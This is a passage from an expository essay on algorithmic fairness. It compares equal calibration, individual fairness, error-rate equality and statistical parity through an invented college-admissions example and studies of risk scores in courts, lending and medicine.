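The score then satisfies both criteria. Equal records get equal scores because S depends only on X. If the similarity metric measures the difference between two people's chances, the difference in their scores equals the distance between the two people, so the scores also meet the similarity condition.

To see that the score is equally calibrated, take the members of group g who have score s. They may have different records, but each of those records has a score of s. By the condition, people in g with any one of these records have the outcome at rate s. Their combined rate is therefore

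P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, G = g) × P(X = x | S = s, G = g) = Σ s × P(X = x | S = s, G = g) = s,

where the sum runs over all the records with score s. The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. This is the stronger version of equal calibration, since the rate equals the score in every group.

Liu and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to prove that a score based on both the record and group membership is always calibrated by group. Such a score may differ between people with equal records. But when group membership adds no information beyond the record, the score is identical to the group-blind score, so one score can meet both criteria.

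The invented college satisfies the condition because each band has the same graduation rate in both groups. Group membership helps predict graduation only for someone who has not seen the test results. That person would expect 56% of all applicants to graduate, but 48% of A's and 64% of B's. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the bands. The share of applicants in the upper band is 40 points higher in B than in A, and the graduation rate is 40 points higher in that band than in the lower one, so the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

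So Ines and Jakob both score 0.8, and Lena scores 0.4. If the college admits everyone above a single threshold, it must treat Ines and Jakob alike, and it cannot admit Lena ahead of either of them. In this case, using the same scores addresses both the complaint about unequal treatment and the complaint about losing a place to someone less qualified.

The condition is sometimes necessary as well as sufficient. If different records always get different scores, everyone with a given score has the same record, so the score can be calibrated in each group only if group membership adds no predictive information beyond the record. This applies to the college, where each of the two bands has its own score. If several records share a score, differences between the groups might cancel out, and the score could be calibrated in each group by chance.

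If the condition nearly holds, so does the agreement. Suppose that, for every record, each group's outcome rate is within 3 points of the score. Then the outcome rate among all of a group's members with the same score is also within 3 points of that score, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that simple models of income came fairly close to equal calibration by race and sex without using either.

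The proof has two limits. First, the condition holds trivially if the record includes group membership, or other features that reveal it exactly. But then people with equal records always belong to the same group, and treating them equally does nothing to ensure that a man and a woman with the same repayment history are treated equally. The protection Binns has in mind requires a record that leaves group membership out. Second, the condition has to hold separately for each way of dividing people into groups, and the result covers only the groups for which it holds. Hu points out that for any imperfect predictor, someone could define a group containing only the people it gets wrong, and the scores would not be calibrated for that group.

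### A rival pairing

Yeom and Tschantz agree with Binns that "we're all equal" supports statistical parity, but they think that "what you see is what you get" supports error-rate equality. They are concerned with what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap between groups in a model's predictions is larger than the gap in the trait the model is meant to predict. They prove that if the records are accurate, error-rate equality rules out disparity amplification and still permits a perfect predictor.

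Predictive parity, the yes/no form of equal calibration, does not prevent a model from widening the difference between groups. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can give one answer to almost everyone in one group and the opposite answer to almost everyone in the other, and still satisfy predictive parity. In a milder case, the invented college's decisions satisfy predictive parity but turn a 16-point gap in graduation into a 40-point gap in admissions. Yeom and Tschantz leave it to future research to find an assumption that would support predictive parity.

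This is a good objection to treating equal calibration as a limit on how far decisions may favour one group. It is a weaker objection to Binns's pairing, because unadjusted individual fairness does not set that limit either. Unadjusted individual fairness allows the same 40-point gap if the metric puts the two bands at distance 1.

Error-rate equality is also a poor match for unadjusted individual fairness. Suppose the college gives every upper-band applicant a chance u of admission and every lower-band applicant a chance l, whatever their group. Future graduates from A have an average chance of (16u + 32l) / 48, and those from B have (48u + 16l) / 64. These averages are equal only if u equals l. So to treat equal records equally and also equalize its error rates, the college must give all 200 applicants the same chance, which means ignoring their records. Yeom and Tschantz's pairing suits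 people who want to limit the gap between groups, and Binns's suits people who want to protect applicants with better records.

### Whether the gap has to come from choices

The proof does not depend on why the groups differ. The college's figures would be the same whether B's applicants had revised harder or A's had gone to underfunded schools. Group membership would still add no information beyond the test band, and the same scores would meet both criteria. The two criteria can therefore agree even when the difference between the groups does not come from personal choice.

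The absence of injustice is not sufficient for the condition to hold either. In Binns's own example, members of B choose to study harder after admission, which a test taken before admission cannot measure. If studying harder makes B's students more likely to graduate than A's students with the same test score, group membership helps predict graduation beyond the score, and the condition fails even though nobody has suffered an injustice.

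The choice premise instead gives the college a moral reason to want both measures. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) support this part of the argument in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They divide people's features into those people are accountable for and those they are not, and ask that people who are alike in the features they are accountable for have the same prospects. Under this scheme, predictive parity corresponds to a luck egalitarian form of equal opportunity if the prediction reflects only what people are accountable for. Someone who believes that a score meets this condition has a luck egalitarian reason to want it equally calibrated.

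Even here, the relevant idea is broader than choice. Heidari and colleagues use "effort" for anything that can justify inequality, and leave society to decide what qualifies. Binns also allows for other explanations, at one point describing the assumption behind equal calibration as personal choice "or some other morally benign cause".

One can also have reason to take records at face value without assuming that the differences they show have a benign cause. Binns treats two kinds of injustice in the bank example together. If clerks recorded women's late payments but overlooked men's, the records are misleading. If single mothers paid late because they had unpredictable expenses, the records may be accurate even though the women's situation is unjust. Friedler and colleagues' assumption that "what you see is what you get" rules out misleading records but not unjust circumstances. A bank could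 therefore accept the assumption while rejecting the claim that women chose to repay less often.

Such a bank might use unadjusted records because it needs to know who will repay, and it might think the injustice should be remedied elsewhere. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden asks whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group membership, which is a separate question from whether it is unfair to the group as a whole. He argues for calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about each person. This argument also applies whether a gap comes from laziness, poverty or chance.

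So any reason for taking records at face value supports both of the measures that Binns pairs with personal choice. The reason still matters because it determines which considerations the measures protect. Equal calibration and an unadjusted metric both treat Omar the same whether he skipped the preparatory course for football or to pay the family's rent. They can protect Pia from losing a place to someone with a weaker record, but they can't show that Omar deserved to be rejected.

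This complicates Binns's conclusion that the real conflict is about what caused the disparities. Two admissions officers might agree that underfunded schools explain the whole gap between A and B. One wants to admit the applicants most likely to graduate and leave the government to fix the schools, while the other thinks the college should make up for what the schools failed to do. They would choose measures from different rows of Binns's table even though they agree about the cause. Binns recognises that how far decision-makers should correct inequalities is a further and more politically difficult question, but the table sorts the measures only by cause.

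## Where equal calibration and unadjusted individual fairness come apart

In the invented college, one set of scores meets both criteria because the scores use the whole record and group membership adds no predictive information to it. Many real scores don't meet these conditions. Some ignore most of the record, and sometimes the same record predicts different outcomes for different groups. Scores calibrated by race may also be miscalibrated by sex, and a cut-off can give nearly identical people opposite decisions.

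### One score for each group

Scores can be equally calibrated without using test results. For example, the college could give each applicant their group's graduation rate as a score, 0.48 in A and 0.64 in B. If it still fills its 80 places with the highest-scoring applicants, all the places go to B. B's 100 applicants have the same score, so the college draws lots among them.

| Chance of a place | Scores by test band | Scores by group |
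|---|---|---|
| Upper band, group A (20 applicants) | 100% | 0% |
| Upper band, group B (60) | 100% | 80% |
| Lower band, group A (80) | 0% | 0% |
| Lower band, group B (40) | 0% | 80% |
| Expected graduates | 64 | 51 |

Ines, who is in A's upper band, has no chance of a place, while Jakob, who has the same record, has an 80% chance. On average, 32 places go to lower-band applicants from B, who are half as likely as Ines to graduate. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, even though the college fails to treat like cases alike and passes over people for less qualified ones. The college also ignores people's choices, because someone in A who reached the upper band by taking a preparatory course still scores 0.48.

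A lender could do much the same without recording anyone's race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, who live mostly in zip codes with high default rates. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default equally often. If the bank estimates risk from zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history, its scores are calibrated by race, and it can use them to justify refusing nearly every Black applicant. The paper compares this to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

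A hypothetical bank has 100 applicants in a northern neighbourhood, 80 white and 20 Black, and 100 in a southern one, 20 white and 80 Black. Among both white and Black applicants, 80% of those in the north and 40% of those in the south have a good credit file. People with a good file repay 95% of the time and everyone else 55% of the time, so the repayment rates are 87% in the north and 71% in the south. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.8.

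If the bank scores by neighbourhood, it lends to 80 white applicants and 20 Black applicants, compared with 72 and 48 if it scores by credit file. Each set of scores is equally calibrated across the two groups. The bank would also do better business with the credit files, making 120 loans instead of 100, with 95% of borrowers repaying instead of 87%.

The neighbourhood scores are harder to fault on grounds of individual fairness than the college's group averages. An address is part of the record, so two people with identical records always get the same score. Anyone who objects has to argue that addresses should not count. If the metric compares only credit files, two people with good files on opposite sides of the boundary are at distance 0, yet only one of them gets a loan.

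Corbett-Davies and Goel generalize the example. Anyone who designs a score can pool low-risk and high-risk members of a group and assign each of them the pool's average risk. The scores remain calibrated but cluster around the group's average. If the average member of a minority group would not qualify for a loan, pooling the group's scores denies loans to its most creditworthy applicants. If the average white defendant is low-risk, pooling white defendants' scores keeps the most dangerous of them out of jail.

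Checking for equal error rates doesn't reliably detect this kind of pooling either. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel pooled more and more of the Black defendants' risk estimates until Black and white defendants had the same false positive rate. By then, the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than guessing, scoring 0.57 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Which Black defendants fell above the cut-off was therefore largely a matter of luck.

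Coarse scores can also result from inexperience or an effort to save money. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that studies customers closely where it can make more money and gives everyone in a poorer community the same low score. Creditworthy people in that community then cannot borrow, even though the lender may have no ill will toward them.

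The college can solve the whole problem by using a richer score. Once it scores people by test band again, Ines and Jakob have equal scores, both rank above the lower band, and the college gains about 13 graduates. But institutions can't always do this. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a lender may have made too few loans in a community to learn from them, or may lack the information needed to identify who would repay.

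### When the same record predicts different outcomes

Now suppose the college does use test results, but upper-band students graduate at a rate of 90% in A and 70% in B. Lower-band students still graduate at 40% in both groups. A group-blind score gives everyone in the upper band 0.75, the average graduation rate of the band's 20 students from A and 60 from B. This is 15 points too low for Ines and 5 points too high for Jakob.

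No score based on the band alone can be equally calibrated here, so the college would have to use group membership, for example by scoring Ines 0.9 and Jakob 0.7.

This makes no difference to admissions when there are 80 places, since everyone in the upper band gets in either way, but it does when there are 50. Using the group-blind score, the college would draw lots among the upper band, giving Ines and Jakob each a 62.5% chance of admission, and would expect 37.5 of the students it admits to graduate. Using the calibrated scores, it would admit Ines for certain, give Jakob a 50% chance, and expect 39 to graduate.

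Jakob can complain that the college did not treat like cases alike, since both applicants have the same test result. Whether Jakob lost out to someone no better qualified depends on what "qualified" means. Ines is no better qualified by test results, but is better qualified if the standard is the chance of graduating. By that standard, the group-blind lottery is unfair because it gives Ines no advantage over Jakob.

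This conflict is most extreme in Hedden's example of unlabelled coins, from *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, because only their room distinguishes them. A metric that ignores rooms puts everyone at distance 0 from each other, so unadjusted individual fairness requires the same score for everyone. The rooms' rates are 10% and 30%, so a score of 0.2 would be too high for every coin in one room and too low for every coin in the other.

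Hedden says that such a conflict is often a reason to collect more information, so that a score can be both calibrated and group-blind. Where that is impossible, some unfairness may be unavoidable, or fairness may not require both. Hedden prefers to give up group-blindness, which is easy to accept when the groups are rooms. Jakob might find it harder to accept a lower score for belonging to B, especially if B were a historically mistreated group.

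### Evidence from courts, lenders and hospitals

Criminal records predict reoffending differently for men and women. In the Broward County data, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and there was a similar two-point difference across the whole scale. Rounding risks to a ten-point scale can cause at most one point of miscalibration, which is too little to explain this difference.

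A court that considered defendants' sex as well as their scores could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and in 2016 its Supreme Court approved this in *State v. Loomis* because it makes the predictions more accurate. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether using sex violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

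In lending, United States law takes the opposite position. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 loans from an online platform whose algorithm set interest rates without using race or gender. They compared profits rather than default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender judges every borrower's risk correctly. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

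These differences suggest that the platform charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. The lender would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same information. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but fair-lending law forbids lenders to use either. The correction would raise Black borrowers' estimated risk, so equal calibration doesn't always help the group that has suffered more discrimination.

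In medicine, leaving out race can lead to deaths if it means that patients who need attention are missed. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* tested a model that helps decide how often women are screened. With race and ethnicity included, the model predicted the right number of advanced cancers among Asian and Black women. Without them, it predicted 28% too many among Asian women and 39% too few among Black women. The share of Black women with advanced cancer whom it rated at intermediate or high risk fell from 75.3% to 47.5%.

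But adding race does not always help. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared two models for emergency patients, one that used race and one that did not. Both were generally well calibrated and were right 76.75% of the time. But among patients who needed admission, the model that used race identified only 43.2% of Black patients and 38.9% of Hispanic patients, compared with 53.5% and 48.9% for the model without race. Using group membership can change who falls above a cut-off without noticeably improving the predictions.

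An adjustment for race that works in one population may also fail in another. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found that adding race to an equation that already used height cut the average error for Asian people by 48.3% in UK Biobank, a large British health database. In NHANES, a US health survey, the same change increased the error by 1.8%. For Hispanic people in NHANES, whom the adjusted equations had to class as "Other", it increased the error by 22.1%.

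A better remedy is to record the factor that explains the difference between the groups. Suppose that everyone in A's upper band has taken advanced mathematics, but only 20 of the 60 people in B's upper band have. In both groups, 90% of upper-band students who took the course graduate, as do 60% of those who didn't take it, which gives B's upper band its overall rate of 70%. The college can now assign scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 without using group membership, and the scores will be equally calibrated across the groups. If Jakob took the course, he scores the same as Ines, and if he didn't, their records are no longer identical.

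Doctors have had some success with this approach. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a calculator that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The 2007 version estimated a 15–18% lower chance for Black and Hispanic women than for white women. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure and performed equally well. The American Heart Association's PREVENT model for heart disease also replaced race, using biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation instead, without losing predictive performance.

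Adding group membership to the score restores calibration, but people with otherwise identical records then get different scores. Adding the features that explain the difference between groups can satisfy both criteria, if the institution can find and measure them. A common alternative is to remove features that predict differently across groups, but Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that this can produce coarse scores like those in the redlining example.

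### What Emily's score of 8 means

In Hu's example of Emily, the 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, the scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. The table gives the outcome rate among people who score 8 in each of eight equally large groups.

| | Black, aged 35 | Black, aged 20 | White, aged 35 | White, aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
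| Women | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Both sexes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The bottom row shows that the scores are calibrated even for combinations of race and age. But the rate is 92.5% for all men and 67.5% for all women. Emily's score therefore means the same as a 35-year-old Black man's if we compare them by race or age, but something different if we compare them by sex.

This is an example of the reference class problem, which goes back to the logician John Venn and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Anyone who estimates one person's chance from a group's rate has to choose a group, and the same person belongs to many groups with different rates. Hu argues that people who say calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone have assumed an answer to this problem without defending it. If calibration by race settled what Emily's score means, learning her sex or age should not change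 anyone's estimate, which is very hard to believe.

The problem can deny people the protection of like treatment. Suppose a score is calibrated by race, so that people who score 6 have the outcome 60% of the time in every racial group, and a court detains everyone who scores 7 or more. Suppose also that a 35-year-old white woman who scores 8 has a 60% chance of the outcome. The court detains her but releases the people who score 6, though their risk is the same. It may even release a man whose risk is slightly higher than hers.

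Hu thinks individuals would take little comfort from the defense that calibration was only meant to protect groups. It is little help to Emily that white people with a given score are, on average, as likely to have the outcome as Black people with the same score. Hu also does not accept Hedden's intermediate position, that calibration protects individuals from being treated unfairly because of their group membership. A predictor usually combines many features, and statistics alone cannot show that a particular woman's score is wrong because she is a woman.

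A court can have good reason to correct women's scores even though, as Hu rightly says, a statistical test cannot identify the cause of an error. If women who score 8 have the outcome much less often than men who score 8, the court is overestimating women's risk, whatever the cause.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called multicalibration. Instead of checking calibration for two groups, the designer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. The scores are multicalibrated if

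|P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) − s| ≤ α

for every score s and every group g in the collection, with an exception for a small fraction of each group. The collection might include every group that someone could pick out by combining up to four recorded features, such as young women with no convictions and a steady job.

The method for producing such scores repeatedly finds errors and corrects them. Suppose the method starts from the college's group averages of 0.48 and 0.64, with a tolerance of 0.05, and the collection contains each test band within each group. In the original example, all of A's applicants start at 0.48, but 80% of the upper band and 40% of the lower band graduate. The method therefore raises the upper band's scores to 0.8 and lowers the lower band's to 0.4. It makes the same two corrections in B. These four corrections recover the scores by test band, so Ines no longer loses to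 lower-band applicants.

The number of past cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups does not require many more cases. Greater precision does. Under the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of cases by about 45. The search for errors can also take a very long time when the collection of groups is large and has no helpful structure.

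The scores need not become much less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that, for any set of competing predictors, some multicalibrated score has an average squared error within 6α of the best predictor's. This guarantee is useful only if α is very small. In the college, each correction makes the scores more accurate.

Auditors can use a similar idea to find errors in an existing score. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) examined a score for enrolling patients in extra care, using synthetic data modelled on 48,784 yearly patient records. Its method searched 148 features of the previous year's records, without using race or sex, for subgroups of patients whose scores were wrong. Half of the Black patients' records were in subgroups whose scores were too low, compared with a third of the white patients' records. An institution can therefore find errors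 that affect one race more than another without using race in the search.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe multicalibration as a compromise between group fairness and accuracy for each individual. If we measure how alike two people are by the difference between their true chances, then predicting every chance correctly would also give people with equal chances equal scores. Multicalibration moves towards this by protecting smaller and smaller groups. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* makes the same comparison with individual fairness.

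That 2026 paper also cites evidence that pursuing only group fairness and accuracy can worsen a related problem, in which several models perform about equally well overall but disagree about particular people.

The compromise protects only groups that are large enough and that someone could identify from the data before the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast was too pessimistic about its sunny days, which were as sunny as the second city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

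This is a reasonable reply to Hu's point that every imperfect predictor is miscalibrated for some group, since a group made up of the predictor's mistakes may be identifiable only in hindsight. But it doesn't apply to Emily's case, where her age, race and sex are all known. Multicalibration helps directly in that case, because her score has to fall from 8 to about 7 if the collection of groups includes 20-year-old white women.

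Hu replies that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Emily may have a disability or a job that the collection leaves out, and the right group for Emily may be wrong for someone else. Hu also argues that we can't use calibration to learn what people's scores mean if we don't know the right group for each person, and that if we have a method for finding it, we can look up each person's chance directly and don't need to rely on calibration for reassurance. On this view, multicalibration may make predictions more accurate without showing that equal scores mean the same thing.

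Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls the reference class problem "not actually a problem". Höltgen thinks that no event has a single true probability, and that predictions are useful for estimating how many events in a set will happen. If a bank makes 100 equal loans and its repayment scores add up to 90, it needs about 90 borrowers to repay, and it doesn't matter which ones. Höltgen therefore concludes that people should choose a prediction method that is calibrated for the sets they care about.

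This works well for a bank or a court, which can average over many decisions, but Emily faces only one. Höltgen accepts that we can't expect calibration when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, though a method's good record still gives some reason to trust its next prediction. The bank and Emily may also care about different sets. Hu's objection is therefore stronger as a warning against telling individuals that calibration guarantees them fair treatment than as a reason for institutions not to calibrate their scores.

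Multicalibration also cannot resolve the conflict over group-blindness. If upper-band students graduate at 90% in A and 70% in B, and the collection includes both groups, the method will give Ines and Jakob different scores. It refines coarse scores by using more of the record, but it may also use group membership when that helps predict the outcome. A designer could leave group membership out of both the scores and the collection, but the scores might then be miscalibrated by group.

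### Nearly identical people on either side of a cut-off

A perfectly calibrated score can still lead to very different decisions for nearly identical people. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single cut-off because it holds everyone to the same standard. Let c be the harm of detaining a defendant and b the benefit of preventing a crime. If the defendant's chance of committing a crime is r, detention is worthwhile when r × b is at least c, which means r is at least c / b. If the benefit is twice the harm, the cut-off is 50%.

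Such a rule never detains a less risky defendant while releasing a riskier one, so no defendant can complain of being passed over for someone less qualified. But it releases a defendant with a 49.9% risk and detains one with a 50.1% risk. For the second defendant, the expected benefit of detention exceeds its harm by only 0.1% of the value of preventing a crime. One of them goes to jail even though the public gains almost nothing from treating the two differently.

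Basing the score on more information can make this problem worse. The college's two test bands are far apart, so no applicant just misses the cut-off. If the college adds essays and interviews, its scores may spread out until the last person it admits has a 0.601 chance of graduating and the first person it rejects has a 0.600. This doesn't violate equal calibration, which applies only to scores.

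The remedy is to change the decision rule. Suppose 20 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0.59 and 0.61, and the college has ten places left. The college could let the chance of a place rise steadily from 0% at 0.59 to 100% at 0.61, instead of admitting the top ten. It would have about 0.02 fewer graduates on average. Two applicants whose scores differ by 0.001 would then have chances five percentage points apart, whereas admitting the top ten could accept one and reject the other.

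That difference is still too large if the similarity metric equals the difference in scores, which would allow a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. Meeting that standard would require a much broader lottery, like the one with chances of 64% and 24% in the original college, and would reduce the number of graduates by far more. Whether the small lottery is fair enough depends on how finely the metric distinguishes people near the cut-off.

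Calibrated categories can also hide the use of different cut-offs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with risk labels, and invented figures for a red group and a blue group show how it works:

| Label | Red group | Blue group | Rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10 people at 50%, 10 at 90% | 20 people at 70% | 70% |
| Medium risk | 20 people at 40% | 10 people at 20%, 10 at 60% | 40% |

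If a court detains everyone with the high-risk label, it detains red defendants with a 50% risk and releases blue defendants with a 60% risk. The labels are equally calibrated, but the red group faces a lower cut-off. A richer score does help here, because anyone who saw the individual percentages would notice the difference, and a court could remove it by applying the same cut-off to everyone's percentage.

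### The same score for everyone

Individual fairness can also hold where equal calibration fails. If the college gives every applicant a score of 0.56, the overall graduation rate, it treats everyone alike, so it cannot violate the similarity condition. But 48% of the people with this score graduate in A and 64% in B, so the score overstates the chances of people in A and understates those of people in B. The college therefore loses the assurance that a score is equally good evidence about members of both groups. Scoring by test band restores that assurance and also lets the college recognize stronger applicants.

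A constant score satisfies unadjusted individual fairness, but it is equally calibrated only when the groups have the same base rate. The scores of 0.48 and 0.64 are calibrated but fail unadjusted individual fairness because they treat Ines and Jakob differently. None of these scores uses the test results.

A score can meet the similarity condition and the weaker version of equal calibration while ranking everyone backwards. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention a score equal to one minus a person's true chance. In the original college, upper-band applicants would score 0.2 and lower-band applicants 0.6. Applicants with equal records would get equal scores, and the bands would still be 0.4 apart. In both groups, 80% of people who score 0.2 would graduate, and 40% of those who score 0.6 would. A college that admitted the highest scorers would fill all 80 places from the lower band and expect 32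 graduates. The merit version of individual fairness rules this out. The stronger version of equal calibration does too, because it requires 60% of people who score 0.6 to graduate.

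## Statistical parity and the intuitions behind it

Equal calibration and unadjusted individual fairness both allow the college to admit 60% of group B and only 20% of group A. Statistical parity forbids this. Let D = 1 mean that a person gets the favourable decision, and let G be the person's group. Parity requires that the probability

P(D = 1 | G = g)

be the same for every group g. Dwork and colleagues also define an approximate version, parity up to bias ε, in which two groups' chances of any outcome may differ by at most ε. When the college admits the whole upper band, it achieves parity only up to 0.4, the size of its decision gap.

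The definition does not use the recorded outcome. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) points out that this distinguishes parity from criteria such as error-rate equality and equal calibration. An auditor can check parity on the day the college sends out its letters, without waiting to see who graduates. Parity between groups of equal size also means that nobody can infer anything about a person's group from the decision. Half of the college's applicants come from A, so under parity half of the people it admits would too, but only a quarter do.

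Because the groups are the same size, parity gives each of them 40 of the 80 places. The table assumes that the college still prefers upper-band applicants within each group.

| | Whole upper band | 40 places per group |
|---|---|---|
| Upper band, group A | 20 of 20 admitted | 20 of 20 admitted |
| Upper band, group B | 60 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Lower band, group A | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Lower band, group B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
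| Expected graduates from A | 16 | 24 |
| Expected graduates from B | 48 | 32 |

Moving 20 places from B's upper band to A's lower band reduces the college's expected graduates from 64 to 56. Under parity, some applicants therefore lose places to less qualified ones, which Jakob wanted to prevent. Lower-band applicants from B also have a complaint, since none of them gets in while a quarter of A's lower band does.

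Statistical parity reflects the idea that no group should bear the effects of unjust circumstances. If group A's applicants have weaker records because their schools were underfunded, parity allocates places as if the schools had been equal.

However, it does not divide degrees equally, since the college would still expect 24 graduates from A and 32 from B. To expect about 27 from each, it would have to give A roughly 47 places and B 33.

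### The argument from responsibility

According to *Fair Models in Credit*, Räz (2021) calls parity "non-conservative" because it forces a change in the status quo, which even a perfect predictor would usually leave in place. Supporters of parity see that change as its purpose, but they need to explain why the status quo should change.

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) reconstruct the moral argument. They start from Friedler and colleagues' distinction between people's real abilities and the records of them, and add an earlier stage, the potential people are born with. Differences between groups can then arise in two places. Measurement bias distorts the records, for example when a test understates what A's applicants can do. "Life's bias" affects the abilities themselves, for example when applicants with equal potential learn less because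 they went to worse schools.

The argument depends on what applicants are responsible for. They are not responsible for a misleading test, so it is unfair for them to be disadvantaged by its errors. They are also not responsible for the schools they grew up with. So if the college should remove the effect of a misleading test, it should also remove the effect of a bad school, even when the test correctly measures the abilities pupils have after attending that school.

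Hertweck and colleagues then limit the argument, because not everything that shapes people's abilities is unjust. The version they consider most plausible requires parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and the gap comes from measurement bias or injustice.

Applying this rule requires a theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions give the worst-off the best prospects they can have. Other philosophers think parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this gives the children an advantage. If reading to children is more common in one culture than another, this could produce a gap in test results that a college would have no duty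 to correct. Hertweck and colleagues add that luck egalitarians and Rawls would agree about many real cases, and would both probably judge the present United States very unjust.

The argument also makes it harder to explain a group's results by its members' choices. Omar may be responsible for skipping the preparatory course to play football. But if both groups have the same potential and A's members skip the course twice as often, something must have caused that difference, and Hertweck and colleagues doubt that individuals could be responsible for it. A college that blames A's choices for the whole gap must therefore explain why A's members choose differently. The bedtime stories show that the explanation need not involve injustice.

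### When groups really differ

A common objection to parity is that it ignores real differences in base rates, such as the college's 16-point gap in graduation rates. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) warns that enforcing parity on data like these may make a model inaccurate. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) agrees that parity is most doubtful when base rates differ, but argues that it can still be justified in some of those cases.

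One reply, based on a point by Dwork and colleagues, is that unequal resources may leave potential undeveloped. This reply works best if the college helps A's lower-band students catch up, because undeveloped potential will not produce graduates by itself. If a preparatory year raised their graduation rate from 40% to 80%, the college could give each group 40 places and still expect 64 graduates, though it would have to pay for the extra teaching.

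Another reply is that parity applies to decisions, so no one has to deny the difference. The college can believe its calibrated scores and still accept having eight fewer graduates so that A does not bear the effects of bad schooling.

Hertweck and colleagues describe a case where neither reply succeeds. In it, a painful disorder shortens children's lives. Every fetus would normally face the same risk, but injustice has forced many mothers in the green group to live near polluting factories, so their children have the disorder more often than children in the orange group. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and doctors have a perfect test for who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the gap is plainly unjust, so the rule requires parity.

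Suppose 20 of 1,000 green fetuses and 10 of 1,000 orange ones have the disorder. Doctors who follow the test treat exactly those 30. To reach parity, they would have to leave some sick children untreated, give healthy ones migraines by treating them unnecessarily, or both, and nobody would be better off. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that no individual has any claim against the accurate decisions, so parity would be wrong here.

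College places are only somewhat different. Most applicants want one whatever their chance of graduating, but Hertweck and colleagues point out that a university too demanding for a student's skills can also do harm. Of the 20 lower-band applicants whom the college admits for the sake of parity, 12 would probably leave without graduating. Parity is easier to defend when nearly everyone selected would benefit.

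Hertweck and colleagues also offer a case in which parity seems right although nobody has suffered an injustice. After a flood, drones look for survivors. The orange group lives mostly in the crowded city and the green group mostly in the suburbs, because people in each group slightly prefer to live near each other. Flights to the city save more people, so a system that maximizes rescues sends nearly all the drones there. Hertweck and colleagues think that everyone equally deserves to be saved, so the groups should have more equal chances.

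Giving both areas the same chance of rescue can mean saving fewer people. In an invented example, each area has 100 people to rescue, and there are 60 flights, each of which can save two people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending 50 flights to the city and 10 to the suburbs saves 110 people, but gives city residents ten times the chance of rescue. Sending 20 to the city and 40 to the suburbs saves 40 people in each area, for a total of 80. Hertweck and colleagues accept that the number of lives saved matters too, and favour a compromise between maximum rescues and full parity.

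The flood example supports parity less strongly than it supports equal chances between individuals. If half of each group lived in the suburbs, sending every drone to the city would satisfy parity, but people in the suburbs would have the same complaint as before. Hertweck and colleagues consider this case less robust than the medical one. They conclude that the cause of a gap is not enough to determine whether parity is required, and that one must also consider how the decisions help and harm people.

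### Who gets the extra places

Even when injustice caused the gap, parity may help the wrong people. Suppose 60 of A's 80 lower-band applicants went to underfunded schools and the other 20 went to good ones. The college satisfies parity whichever of them get the 20 extra places. If it draws lots, about 15 places will go to applicants from underfunded schools. If it chooses the applicants with the most polished essays, all 20 may go to those from good schools.

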